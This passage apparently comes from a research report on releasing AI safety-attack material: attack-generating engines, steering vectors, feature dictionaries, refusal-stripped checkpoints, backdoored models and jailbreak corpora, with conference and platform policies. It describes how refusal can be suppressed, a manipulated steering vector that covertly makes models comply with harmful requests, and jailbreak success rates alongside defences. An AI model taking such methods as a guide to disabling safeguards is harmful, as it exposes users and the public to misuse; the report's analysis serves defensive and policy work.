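Sheng and colleagues plan to publish the engine that turns papers into code, the evaluation harness and cleaned configuration templates. They will screen every runnable attack module the engine produces before releasing it, and will either clean the high-risk modules or restrict them to verified academic researchers who ask. Their checklist requires a stated purpose for each item, an assessment of misuse, removal of risky content, a choice of access level, documentation, and a new review when capabilities or misuse change. The cleaning step includes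 testing whether others can still verify the results.

Someone with the engine, the original paper and access to capable models can regenerate a module that the team withheld. The screening mainly stops people who cannot or will not run the engine, so a publisher should judge an attack-writing tool by the attacks it can produce.

In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, Shi, Chen and Shen (2026) withheld their code and fitted direction for a 320-billion-parameter model whose altered weights were already public. They did so because the code would work on many other models, and they acknowledge that this decision makes their results harder to verify.

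Some modules fall between these cases. If a claim in the paper depends on the module, readers need some way to run it. If the module works with little change on models far beyond those in the paper, publishing it adds more risk, and the publisher should consider giving access only to reviewers and other researchers on request. When both are true, restricted access is usually better than publishing the module or withholding it entirely.

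### Whether withholding code delays anyone

The experiments with CIPHER are a rare measurement of how much code matters when the paper is public. The agents rebuilt eleven published attacks on image generators, seven with public code and four from the paper alone. Sheng and colleagues then ran each rebuilt attack under its original test conditions and compared its success rate with the published one. The average difference was 1.4 percentage points for attacks with public code and 6.6 points for those without. The table shows the four without code.

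| Attack | Published success rate | Success rate when rebuilt | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 81.5% | 89.4% | 7.9 |
| B | 100% | 92.8% | 7.2 |
| C | 90.0% | 79.1% | 10.9 |
| D | 71.5% | 71.8% | 0.3 |

In this experiment, the missing code hindered verification more than it hindered the attacks. A gap of 7 to 11 points is a problem for a scientist who wants to verify a result, but it matters much less to a misuser, who only needs an attack that works. All four rebuilt attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time, and A did better than the original.

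The delay was also short. The system took an average of 13 minutes to produce a verified version of each of the nine attacks that the team timed, and only six or seven minutes for C and D. Nobody rewrote any code by hand. The agents ran on commercial models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, whose safeguards, if any, did not prevent the work.

Missing files and data caused more trouble. Attack C's developers had not released their fine-tuned model or its training examples, so the agents could rebuild only a simpler version of the method. Attack B's developers had withheld 1,000 prompts, some settings and the exact scoring thresholds. Withholding trained files and data will therefore usually slow people down more than withholding the program that uses them.

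Four attacks are a small sample, and papers without code may differ from the others in ways that affect how hard they are to rebuild. None of the eleven attacks steers a language model. The result also depended on a purpose-built system. In three comparison runs with simpler coding tools, two produced a module that matched the paper, but none produced a complete working pipeline. But basic steering needs less code than many of these attacks, so the delay for a simple steering method may well be even shorter.

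Publishing one attack module may also make other attacks easier to rebuild. CIPHER stores the code it has verified and reuses it for later papers. On one attack held out for this test, a version written without stored code succeeded 45.3% of the time, compared with 57.0% for a version written with code from nine other papers in storage. This is only one attack, but it suggests that a publisher who assesses each module separately could underestimate how much a whole collection helps people rebuild other attacks.

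Withholding code still delays people who cannot program and don't know how to direct an agent. The rapid growth in stripped models after Heretic automated a known method suggests that this group is large. A full description in the paper gives anyone more skilled most of what the publisher withheld. A publisher who needs a longer delay also has to leave details out of the paper, and should then limit its claims to what readers or reviewers can still check.

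### What conferences and GitHub require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has a 16-question checklist for papers. Question 11, "Safeguards", is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse". Authors may answer "not applicable", which, under the guidelines, means the paper poses no such risks.

Several steering papers give this answer because they release only code. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) states that "The release consists of steering code". Vu and Nguyen say that they release no data or models, although their public code can steer refusal. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also reports releasing no data, but under question 5 it reports open access to "the data and code". This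 may refer to existing public datasets, in which case the two answers are compatible but carelessly worded.

The answer is defensible because the question mentions data and models but not code. As a statement about risk, though, it's unsound, because when the target model's weights are public, steering code can supply the one part that a misuser lacks. Dalili and colleagues acknowledge risks from harmful steering in their answer to question 10, on broader impacts. A more useful answer to question 11 would cover what the code can do to a model's refusals, how this compares with existing public tools, and what the team left out.

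NeurIPS reviewers can't reject a paper simply because it lacks code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark. But the checklist still calls for a reasonable way to reproduce the results, which for a new algorithm can be a clear description of how to rebuild it. A team that withholds its code to slow down misusers may therefore end up publishing instructions for recreating it.

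Security conferences have the opposite default. For USENIX Security 2026, the USENIX association required authors to make their code and data available during review or explain in an "Open Science" appendix why they could not. According to the summary of this rule in secartifacts' *Ethics and open science policy*, failure to share leads to immediate rejection, even after acceptance. The call for artifacts allows for ethical concerns, such as unpatched exploits, but USENIX still expects authors to publish everything else and rejects papers that withhold material without a satisfactory reason. A divided repository fits this rule well because authors can publish the library and the harness and explain in the appendix why the attack modules are missing.

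The preliminary call for the 2027 conference keeps the Open Science appendix alongside one on ethical considerations. USENIX asks reviewers to judge the ethics of the research and its implications, and the programme committee can reject a paper on ethical grounds. The 2026 template for CCS, another major security conference, has the same two sections and follows the USENIX ethics policy. Unlike question 11 at NeurIPS, these rules give reviewers a reason to ask about steering code.

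GitHub's rules are more permissive. Its *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) announced, after a month of public discussion, that GitHub explicitly permits dual-use security content. GitHub still allows such content and assumes that people post it with good intentions. It forbids using the platform in direct support of unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, such as downtime or data loss. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict a project to disrupt an ongoing attack, usually by requiring visitors to log in. It removes content only as a last resort, and owners can appeal.

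This policy gives little guidance on whether releasing a steering tool is wise. Its definition of technical harm does not cover a model that writes fraudulent letters after someone has suppressed its refusals, so code can fully comply with the policy and still carry a high marginal risk. Licence terms can differ between parts of a divided repository, but they do not change that risk by themselves.

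For potentially harmful research, GitHub also recommends describing the harmful content in the README file or code comments and listing a contact for abuse reports in a SECURITY.md file. It treats npm, its registry of JavaScript packages, as a place for running code, not for research. Most steering tools are written in Python and would not be published on npm, but the distinction is useful for them too. A publisher who releases attack modules for study can leave them as source code in a labelled repository and keep them out of any package that installs with one command.

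## Releasing feature dictionaries, steering vectors and altered checkpoints

Someone who downloads only a steering program still has to find a direction to steer in. Trained files contain the result of that search, so they can help an unskilled user more than the program that produced them. An altered checkpoint helps more than a general feature dictionary because the user only has to load it, whereas the dictionary leaves most of the search to the user.

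Trained files are also specific to one model. A vector made for Llama 3.1 8B usually will not work on another model, but a steering program may need only small changes to do so. A publisher can therefore limit the risk of trained files by choosing which model to make them for.

### From dictionary to checkpoint

The table lists the files in order of how directly people can use them.

| File | What the user still has to do | What the publisher can leave out |
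|---|---|---|
| General feature dictionary | Run the model, find a relevant feature, write some code and test strengths | A ready-made interface; individual features, though this holds back little |
| Labelled feature | Look up its number and choose a strength | Labels for features that weaken refusal |
| Vector for one behaviour | Load it at the right layer and strength | The vector, together with the examples and activations behind it |
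| Altered checkpoint | Load it like any other model | The checkpoint itself, in favour of test results or a version of a much smaller model |

A general feature dictionary leaves much of the work to its user. One of Alibaba's dictionaries covers Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters and 64 layers. According to Qwen's model card, each layer has its own file with the encoder and decoder for 81,920 features. That makes more than 5 million features in all, none of them named in the files. The technical report *Qwen-Scope* (2026) describes how to find a useful one. Users collect examples that show the behaviour they want to change and examples that don't, run both through the encoder, and pick the features whose average values differ most. They then have to find a steering strength that changes the behaviour without ruining the text.

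Anyone who has collected those examples could skip the dictionary and compute a steering vector from them directly. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a good set of dictionaries takes a lot of resources compared with computing steering vectors. A general dictionary is therefore mostly unnecessary for someone with a single harmful goal. It is more useful to people who don't yet know what they are looking for, such as researchers trying to find out why a model misbehaves.

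Deleting the features that affect refusal before releasing a dictionary achieves little once people have the files. McDougall and colleagues found features on different layers that represented roughly the same concept, so the publisher would have to find and delete every near-copy. Even then, anyone with suitable examples could compute a similar direction without the dictionary. Goodfire's filter made more sense because it worked inside a hosted service, where the company could check what users asked for.

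Deleting features from a dictionary can also prevent harmless uses of it. The Qwen team looked for the features behind a fault that makes a model repeat itself endlessly. The same features were active when a user asked the model to repeat a question and when the model copied out the options of a multiple-choice test. A publisher who deleted them as faulty would have made normal repetition harder to study.

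When a released feature has a label, users don't have to search for it themselves. *Qwen-Scope* identifies feature 6159 as responding to Chinese text, and suppressing it stopped a model from slipping Chinese into an English answer. Steering with another feature, 36398, turned the continuation of a modern Chinese story into classical prose. With the feature number, the right dictionary and some sample code, a user can try to reproduce either effect without collecting any examples. A label for a feature that weakens refusal would save the same work for someone trying to misuse the model.

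Withholding such a label mainly stops people who are only browsing, because others can have a language model propose one, as Goodfire did. Publishers should be most careful when they release labels with an interface, because users then don't need to write code either. Qwen's model card includes a demo program that starts with a single command. A publisher could leave out such a program and still give researchers everything they need.

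Some publishers may want others to monitor a feature without being able to steer with it. They could release only the encoder, which reads features, and withhold the decoder, whose columns serve as steering vectors, but this is weak protection. In Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind's collection of dictionaries, the encoder starts training as the transpose of the decoder, so a feature's encoder weights may still resemble its steering vector afterward. A user could also run the encoder on many texts, select those that activate the feature, and compute a steering vector from the model's activations on them.

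A steering vector for one behaviour is a small file that ordinary software can apply. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, loads a downloaded vector with a single command-line option. Hugging Face hosts ready-made vectors for several open-weight models, including versions of Llama 3 and Mistral Large. The user needs to be comfortable with a command line but need not know how the vector works.

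For a harmless vector, the publisher should include the layer, the recommended strength and the examples, because others need them to check it. If a vector suppresses refusal and the publisher leaves out only the strength, a misuser could find it in a few trial runs, so the publisher has to withhold the whole vector and anything from which others could recompute it. This includes the same vector with its sign reversed, which a project might otherwise release as a safety tool.

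Users of an altered checkpoint do not have to steer it, which is convenient when the change is useful. For example, the Qwen team retrained models to keep features for unwanted languages low. In the smallest model, the share of answers with unexpected Chinese fell from 0.81% to 0.22%, and users get this benefit without a dictionary. A checkpoint without refusals is just as convenient, which makes it the riskiest of the four files to publish. The publisher of a paper can often leave it out and report the measurements instead, or demonstrate the change on a small model, where Dombrowski and colleagues found that removing safeguards increases dangerous capability less.

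### Qwen-Scope and Gemma Scope 2

Two of the largest developers of open-weight models have published feature dictionaries for their own models. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025 and said it was, to its knowledge, the largest open release of interpretability tools by an AI laboratory (*Gemma Scope 2*, 2025). Alibaba Cloud announced Qwen-Scope in April 2026.

| | Qwen-Scope | Gemma Scope 2 |
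|---|---|---|
| Models | 7 models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters | 10 Gemma 3 models: five sizes from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, each as a base model and a chat model |
| Contents | 14 sets of sparse autoencoders, each covering every layer of one model | Sparse autoencoders at three points in every layer, transcoders, and networks that span several layers |
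| Features per autoencoder | About 32,000 to 128,000 | About 16,000 to 1 million |
| Features active at a time | 50 or 100 | About 10 to 150 |
| Ways to try it | A demo program that users can run themselves | A tutorial notebook and a demo hosted by Neuronpedia |
| Terms | The model card forbids harmful content and non-scientific interference with models | CC-BY-4.0, a licence that allows almost any use with credit |

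A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but approximates one step of the model's computation instead of reconstructing its activations. Researchers use transcoders to trace how a model arrives at an answer. For steering, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends sparse autoencoders with about 262,000 features, trained on four selected layers of each model.

The releases differ in their coverage of chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind trained a separate version of every dictionary for chat models, partly so that researchers could study refusal and the prompts that get around it. Six of the seven models in Qwen-Scope are base models, which have not had this training. Qwen says that a dictionary for a base model is usually also suitable for exploring models trained further from it, so a publisher who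 releases only base-model dictionaries should assume that people will use them on chat models.

Google DeepMind also draws attention to features that a more cautious publisher might hide. The hosted demo, Neuronpedia's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), focuses on safety-relevant features in the largest chat model. One example in the announcement is a feature that seems to represent online scams and fraudulent emails. A company could use the feature to detect scams, but someone could also try steering with it to make a model write more scam-like text. Steering adds little for a fraudster who can ask a stripped model to write the email.

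The defensive benefits are easier to measure for Qwen-Scope. The Qwen team used a dictionary to find safety-related features that its existing training examples rarely activated, then generated new examples to activate them. A model trained on 4,000 ordinary safety examples and 4,000 of these new ones reached 77.75% accuracy on safety tests. Accuracy was 72% when the team generated the second 4,000 examples without the dictionary, and 71.75% with 8,000 ordinary examples. The developer was testing its own tool, but the comparison isolates what the dictionary contributed.

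Another of the team's experiments suggests that steering is better suited to misuse than to improving a model. The team first tried to steer a model towards better answers for use in training, but steering could not make it reason correctly through several steps and risked making the text less fluent. The team then steered the model into endless repetition, so that training could penalise it, and this worked in models of three sizes. The team explains that "undesirable behaviors are easier to induce than correct ones". A publisher should therefore not assume that a feature that does little to improve a model will also do little when someone uses it to cause harm.

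Even so, both releases are fairly easy to defend. The models were already public, misusers had cheaper ways to change them, and few outsiders could afford to train dictionaries on this scale. To produce Gemma Scope 2, Google DeepMind stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters in total. It is less certain how much the releases benefit science. Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in its announcement that it had made fundamental research on such tools a lower priority, but still hoped the community would find them useful.

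### Checking a vector before using it

A shared file can also harm the person who downloads it. In June 2026, Aidakhmetov and colleagues showed that a steering vector can produce its advertised behaviour while also making a model comply with harmful requests. They tested Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B with vectors for four harmless behaviours, which were answering in Spanish, in French, in lowercase letters or with bold text. For each model and behaviour, they compared a manipulated vector with an unmanipulated one at the same strength.

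With the manipulated vectors, the models complied with 20% to 55% of harmful requests. With the honest vectors, they complied with less than 11% in seven of the eight combinations and 25% in the eighth. On ordinary prompts the manipulated vectors worked about as well as the honest ones, and in the two cases with the largest differences they worked better. A company that downloaded such a vector to format its chatbot's answers could disable part of its safeguards without noticing.

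The team tried several ways to catch the manipulation.

| Check | What it caught |
|---|---|
| Recompute the vector from the examples supplied with it | Nothing, because the vector really did come from those examples |
| Try the vector on ordinary prompts | Nothing reliable; only one combination looked suspicious, and there the honest vector worked just as poorly |
| Have a language model screen the examples for harm or tampering | 17 of 960 manipulated examples |
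| Compare the vector with the model's refusal direction | A clear difference between honest and manipulated vectors in all eight combinations |
| Remove the part of the vector that affects refusal | On average, 82% of the added compliance with harmful requests |

Screening the examples failed because the manipulated ones looked harmless, even though the screener, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was well calibrated. It flagged all 128 openly harmful prompts in a control group and none of the 448 harmless texts. If recomputing the vector produces a match, that proves the file belongs to the examples, but the examples may still be unsound. Similarly, a checksum or digital signature only shows that a file is the one its publisher uploaded.

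The more successful checks use the direction in the model's activations that governs refusal. A defender needs the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts to estimate it. Cosine similarity then measures how closely the steering vector aligns with the direction that suppresses refusal, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. Unmanipulated vectors had similarities within 0.10 of zero, while the average for manipulated vectors ranged from 0.22 to 0.59.

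A defender can reject a suspicious vector or clean it with one subtraction:

**cleaned vector = *v* − (*v* · *r*) *r***

Here *v* is the downloaded vector and *r* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The dot product *v* · *r* is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose *v* is (3, 4) and *r* is (1, 0). The dot product is 3 and the length of *v* is 5, so the cosine similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. The cleaned vector is (0, 4), which has no component along the refusal direction.

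Cleaning changed the rate at which the vectors produced their advertised behaviour by at most 9 percentage points. It barely affected the honest vectors, so a user could clean every downloaded vector without first deciding which ones to trust. Li and Kasneci found a similar result for vectors that accidentally weakened refusal.

An attacker who knows about the similarity check could try to stay below the threshold. The team tested this on the combination with the strongest effect, Llama 3.1 8B with lowercase text. At a threshold of 0.10, compliance with harmful requests fell from 55% to 5.7%, close to the 4.3% for the honest vector. This is encouraging, but it covers only one combination on a fairly small model. Both checks also test only for effects on refusal, so a vector that made a model favour a product or give worse medical advice could pass them.

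Aidakhmetov and colleagues conclude that users have to test a shared vector on harmful prompts as well as on the prompts it was made for. A careful publisher can do much of this testing in advance. The release should give the refusal rate with and without the vector at the recommended strength, the vector's similarity to the refusal direction, and the examples, so others can repeat the measurements. Users should still run their own tests, because a dishonest publisher could invent the numbers.

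The file format also affects how safe a release is to load. Qwen-Scope uses PyTorch's own format, whose files can contain code that runs when someone loads them without the right restrictions. The safetensors format stores only the numbers and a description of them, so it is safer for vectors and dictionaries from unfamiliar sources.

### Releasing models with deliberate flaws

Researchers sometimes build a fault into a model to find out whether their methods can detect it. Other researchers would like to use the same model to test their own detectors, but someone might be able to misuse it without changing it.

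Russinovich (2026) openly released the detectors and training-data generators from *What the Model Cannot See*. Researchers must request the backdoored checkpoints, which contain a hidden fault, and each request needs approval because these files are directly usable. Approval is therefore required for the files that would save a misuser the most work. This stops people who would only have downloaded such a model, but it cannot stop a skilled person from training a similar one.

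Aidakhmetov and colleagues chose a more open release for their flawed vectors. They published the attack, defence and evaluation code under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, and described the manipulated examples and vectors as intended for safety research only. They chose this approach because they had published defences alongside the attack, and because few people share steering vectors so far, which gives the developers of llama.cpp and the sites that host vectors time to add checks.

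The second reason is convincing because the people at risk are those who download vectors, and they have every reason to install a fix, unlike a misuser with an old copy of a model. The first reason is somewhat overstated. The team writes that its two defences together neutralise the attack in every combination tested, but cleaning left 18% of the added compliance on average, and the team tested the threshold against an attacker who adapts in only one combination.

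A publisher can often avoid the choice by planting a harmless fault. For testing whether a detector finds hidden behaviour, a small model that secretly prefers a certain colour may work as well as one that secretly ignores safety rules. The results may not carry over to more dangerous faults, so a publisher who makes claims about those still needs a realistic model and should consider approving access requests one by one. Either way, the checkpoint's name and description should mention the fault, so that nobody deploys it by mistake.

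### What Hugging Face allows

Most of these files end up on Hugging Face, whose content policy governs what can stay there. According to ConductAtlas, an archive of platforms' terms, the policy restricts "Content designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* dates the policy April 10, 2025, and had recorded no changes as of its last capture in October 2026.

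The word "designed" could allow models without safeguards because, as Stokel-Walker explains, removing a model's safeguards does not necessarily mean that its maker designed it for attacks. The clause on malicious code, if read literally, could cover any capable model that writes malware on request. Hugging Face does not seem to read it this way, since thousands of models with their safeguards removed remain on the site.

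The removal in October 2026 suggests that a model's advertised purpose affects whether it is taken down. The removed model was a version of GLM-5.3 whose name described it as abliterated "for offensive cyber". Another GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed, from the same uploader but without those words in its name, was still available in November to anyone who accepted its conditions. If the name made the difference, an uploader could comply by renaming the model, which would leave it just as dangerous.

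Even this line is not consistent, because Stokel-Walker found that models from other uploaders were still available although their makers openly advertised them for offensive hacking. One was also a version of GLM-5.3, and its makers claim to have tested it by generating ransomware and working keyloggers, which secretly record what people type. Hugging Face did not answer when asked why it had removed one model and left the others. It may not have reviewed them, or it may apply a standard that it has not explained. Publishers therefore cannot assume that Hugging Face considers a model acceptable just because it is still on the site.

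Legitimate projects also face this uncertainty. Hugging Face can remove files and suspend accounts, and ConductAtlas notes that the company may act against content outside its listed categories but hasn't defined the criteria. A team that publishes a flawed model for research should explain its purpose on the page, give a contact address and keep its own copy. Another clause, which may apply only to users in Australia, requires uploaders to minimise the risk that people could use their files to generate child sexual abuse material or pro-terror material. Somebody who has removed a model's refusals would struggle to show that they had minimised that risk.

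When a site removes models, users may move them elsewhere. In May 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image-generation models, announced that it would ban models that depict real people, after pressure from payment processors. It gave uploaders a short time before removing the models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save them, and 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that they uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. The effort began before the announcement, when Civitai first indicated that its rules would change.

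## Withholding or sharing collections of attacks

A team testing whether a steering tool strengthens or weakens refusal has to try harmful requests on the model, and often prompts written to get past its safeguards. The resulting collection of attacks can help others check the findings and build better defences, but parts of it can also help people who want to misuse models. It is better to decide separately whether to publish each part, because an all-or-nothing choice means either exposing the risky parts or withholding the useful ones.

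### What a corpus contains

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is a published benchmark of attacks on four language models. Each record contains a harmful request, the wording the attacker tried, the model's response, a label for whether the attack succeeded, and settings such as the number of attempts.

| Part | What a misuser gains | What a defender does with it |
|---|---|---|
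| Harmful request, in plain words | Little, since most models refuse it | Measures refusal before and after a change |
| Attack wording | Skips the work of finding a prompt that succeeds | Tests a safeguard or trains a model to resist |
| Harmful output | Can use it without any model | Checks or redoes the success labels |
| Success labels and settings | Learns which attacks to try first, if the wording is public too | Recalculates success rates and compares defences |

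Plain requests carry little risk in most projects, and many lists of them are public. In a steering project, however, they can also be used to compute a vector that suppresses refusal. *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation* (Young and Moody, 2026) collects 1,554 requests for malicious code and mentions that a companion paper uses them to compute refusal directions. Withholding a list of ordinary requests would still protect almost nothing, since other public lists could be used instead. Withholding a list that experts wrote about a specialised danger could protect more, because the questions themselves may show a novice what to ask.

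Attack prompts vary in how many requests and models they work on. Chao and colleagues tested a popular template, a fixed text into which a user can paste any request. It got the open-weight model Vicuna to comply with 90 of a benchmark's 100 harmful requests. A prompt that works for only one request on one model saves a misuser much less work, so a publisher should assess templates separately from such prompts.

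Harmful outputs can be the most dangerous part of a collection of attacks. Young and Moody distinguish requests for working malicious code from requests for information that a person would still have to apply. The same distinction is useful for outputs, because a finished program takes less skill to use than an explanation. Dombrowski and colleagues left the harmful answers out of their safety-gap toolkit.

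Defenders sometimes need the outputs, however, because success labels are unreliable. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with the majority view of three human experts, and agreement ranged from 56% to 91%. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave one judge the same saved outputs twice. It labelled 83% to 94% of them harmful when the team gave it the full attack prompt as the target behaviour, but only 3% to 18% when they gave it the original request. Nobody could have found this from the labels alone. A publisher who withholds outputs should at least have a second judge score them and report how often the two judges agree.

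Hong and colleagues published a prompt collection with a field that separates plain harmful requests from reworded ones. A publisher can go further by storing each part of a corpus in its own file and using a shared number to link the parts of each record. The publisher can then open the requests and labels to everyone and set tighter conditions for access to the attack wording and outputs.

### How much to release

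Publishing everything gives readers the most to work with. Hong and colleagues posted 445,752 prompts for getting past safeguards and, in a separate dataset, 166,200 outputs from their own tests on harmful requests. The prompts came from 48 existing sources, so publishing them mainly saved people the work of collecting them.

Some publishers redact part of the corpus. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a study of attacks on three closed models, omits the successful prompts. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) removes only usernames and credentials from attacks found on GitHub. A redacted corpus can leak in the same way as a divided repository, because a model's answer often repeats the request and some of its framing. The publisher should try to reconstruct a few removed prompts from what is left.

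If a publisher releases only the results, readers get the success rates and a description of the method. They can compare those rates with those from other studies but cannot tell whether a "success" was a dangerous answer or a harmless one that the judge misclassified.

Sharing on request lets some outsiders check the details, but somebody has to assess each request for as long as the offer stands. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) takes this approach with 664 attacks that had beaten defended models. Its abstract reads "We release 664 attacks", which readers could easily take to mean that the prompts are public. A publisher should state the access conditions wherever the paper mentions the collection.

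Withholding the whole corpus makes most sense when an attack still works on a widely used service, or when the outputs would be dangerous in anyone's hands. The publisher can still print a hash of each file, a short code computed from its contents. If the file becomes available later, readers can use the hash to confirm that it is the one used in the paper. A file that contains only a short prompt needs random text added before it is hashed, because otherwise someone could guess the prompt and confirm the guess by comparing hashes.

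| Project | Open to anyone | Restricted or removed | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues | Prompts, outputs and labels | Nothing, but AI companies received the material first | Most attack code and the information itself were already public; the prompts can train safer models |
| Hong and colleagues | Prompts, outputs and labels | Nothing | Reproducible comparisons and tests of defences justify a risk that remains |
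| Nakibly and Babo | All findings, including working attacks | Usernames and credentials | Developers need real attacks to test their agents |
| Young and Moody | Labels and code, from publication | Prompt text, for approved researchers only | Precaution against misuse |
| Bayoumi and colleagues | The paper | Code and attacks, for research on request | Defenders lack attacks on defended models; the wording adds little for misusers |
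| Owiredu-Ashley | Code, logs and scores | Exact prompts and two of the five objectives | Exact wording could help misusers without enough benefit to research |

These restrictions do not always cover the parts that create the risk. Owiredu-Ashley got past the models' safeguards in four of 15 conversations. The paper omits descriptions of two objectives, but the attacks failed against all three models on both, so the descriptions would not have pointed anyone to a successful attack. The paper lists its attacker model, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained to write attack prompts, among the released items, so withholding four of that model's prompts achieves little.

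Restricting access to Young and Moody's prompt bank also offers less protection than it appears to, because every prompt comes from one of four public benchmarks and the labels are due to be open. They note that readers could rebuild a smaller comparison set from its public source with the published labels. The restriction is easier to justify as a way of handling other people's work, because two of the four benchmarks had no explicit licence and Young and Moody promise to remove a contributor's prompts within 30 days of a request. The access terms also prohibit training models to produce more malicious code.

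### The case for withholding

Publishing the wording of attacks can save a misuser work. In three of Owiredu-Ashley's four successful attacks, the first prompt was enough, and all three judges gave the answer the highest possible score for compliance. Such prompts are harder to write for someone who relies on ordinary chatbots, because GPT-4 refused about 85% of Owiredu-Ashley's requests to write them. Chao and colleagues found that one attack, which started from a template its developers had tuned by hand, needed an average of only two attempts on Vicuna and three on GPT-3.5. Those averages exclude the work of preparing the template, work that anyone who downloads the template can skip.

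Public corpora can also help people build attack tools. Owiredu-Ashley trained the attacker model on about 10,700 examples, drawn from three public benchmarks and extended with machine-written variations. Training took about ten hours on one data-centre graphics processor.

Attack prompts are more useful against hosted models, where an attacker can usually change only the prompt. Someone who can use a copy of an open-weight model with its safeguards removed has little need for them. The case for withholding is therefore strongest for prompts that also work on hosted models, even if the project studied only open-weight models.

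Publishing a collection of attacks can also ruin it as a test. Developers may train on the prompts deliberately or pick them up by accident with other text from the web. Their models then learn to refuse the published wording but may still comply with a variation of it, so a good score is only weak evidence of safety.

There is some evidence of this. Bayoumi and colleagues set aside two public benchmarks, one of them JailbreakBench, because their prompts succeeded only 0.7% and 2.2% of the time on models with no added defence. Young and Moody cite an earlier study by Young in which a safety filter's accuracy was more than 50 percentage points lower on new attacks than on public prompts.

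Neither result shows that anyone trained on the tests. Developers may have improved refusal in general, and the new attacks may have been harder. Bayoumi's two models still gave harmful answers to 34% and 22% of the prompts in HarmBench, a public benchmark about as old as JailbreakBench. Hong and colleagues tried 300 plain requests from three public benchmarks on 29 models. Of the 50 requests that most often drew harmful answers, 29 came from JailbreakBench. The two teams used different models and judges, but public prompts clearly do not all stop working on every model at the same time.

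Chao and colleagues argue for publication partly because developers can train models on the prompts to make them safer. But prompts used in training are no longer a fair test of those models. A publisher can serve both purposes by splitting the corpus at random before release and keeping one part private. If a model later refuses 95% of the public prompts but only 60% of the private ones, the 35-point gap would suggest that it had learned the public part, since a random split of a large corpus should make both parts about equally hard. The private part also needs to be used carefully, because testing a hosted model on it reveals the prompts to the company running that model.

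### The case for openness

Withholding prompts makes results harder to check. Chao and colleagues name it as one of three reasons why many attack studies are not reproducible, along with closed code and hosted models that change over time. In *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley held one conversation for each pairing of objective and model, so chance could explain much of the difference between models. Readers cannot test this by repeating the conversations, because they don't have the prompts and the closed models may have changed since.

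Others can sometimes check an attack's overall success rate by rerunning the attack program, without the original prompts. Bayoumi and colleagues ran their automated attack a second time on 100 requests, with a different random starting point. Both runs succeeded 72 times against an undefended model and 48 times against their strongest defence. But about a quarter of the individual requests had a different outcome, so checking a claim about particular attacks requires the prompts themselves.

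Secrecy can also leave developers with defences that stop only weak attacks. Bayoumi and colleagues tested defences on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They first tried each of 300 public prompts once, then had a second language model write its own prompts for the same harmful behaviours, with up to ten attempts per behaviour. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts |
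|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7% | 47.7% | 34.0% | 74.3% |
| Reminding the model of its safety duties | 8.0% | 16.3% | 23.3% | 60.3% |
| Marking the user's text as data | 7.0% | 31.3% | 20.3% | 56.7% |
| Both, plus a check of each answer | 4.0% | 11.7% | 9.7% | 45.0% |

On Llama, the two simple defences looked equally good against the fixed prompts, but marking the text was nearly twice as easy to beat as the other. A company that relied on the public prompts could have picked the worse defence. Bayoumi and colleagues point out that nearly all public collections contain attacks on undefended models, and offer their 664 prompts to fill this gap.

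But a fixed collection cannot fill much of that gap, because most of the increase on Qwen came from being able to try again. An attacker that never saw the model's replies still succeeded on 70 of the 100 sampled requests without a defence and 41 with the strongest one, not far below the 72 and 48 of an attacker that did see them. The 664 prompts are the final results of past attempts and do not change in response to a new defence. A defender who wants a realistic test needs the attack program more than the prompts, although the program is also more useful to someone intent on misuse.

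Open collections let newcomers study attacks without paying to generate them. Owiredu-Ashley, who had no institutional funding, planned 6,000 conversations but could afford only a small fraction of them. Young and Moody intend to give access to "bona fide researchers", which could exclude independent researchers unless the publisher explains how they can qualify.

The part of an attack collection that newcomers use most may not be the risky part. Two months after the first version of JailbreakBench appeared, Chao and colleagues listed two papers that had used its attack records and at least six that had used its plain requests. Releasing only the requests and labels would have served most of these early users. However, the plain requests also supported research into removing refusal, since one of the six papers was the work by Arditi and colleagues behind abliteration.

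### How well attacks work on other models

Bayoumi and colleagues took the attacks that had worked against a defended Qwen model and tried each one once on Llama with the same defence. Only 7% succeeded. They cite this as one reason why sharing the collection adds little for someone who wants to do harm.

The published success rates imply that 486 of the 664 attacks worked on Qwen, so about 34 worked on both models. A determined attacker could probably do better, since the models' answers vary between tries and the team tried each prompt only once. Llama was also the harder target throughout the study, and the team does not report how well attacks on Llama worked on Qwen.

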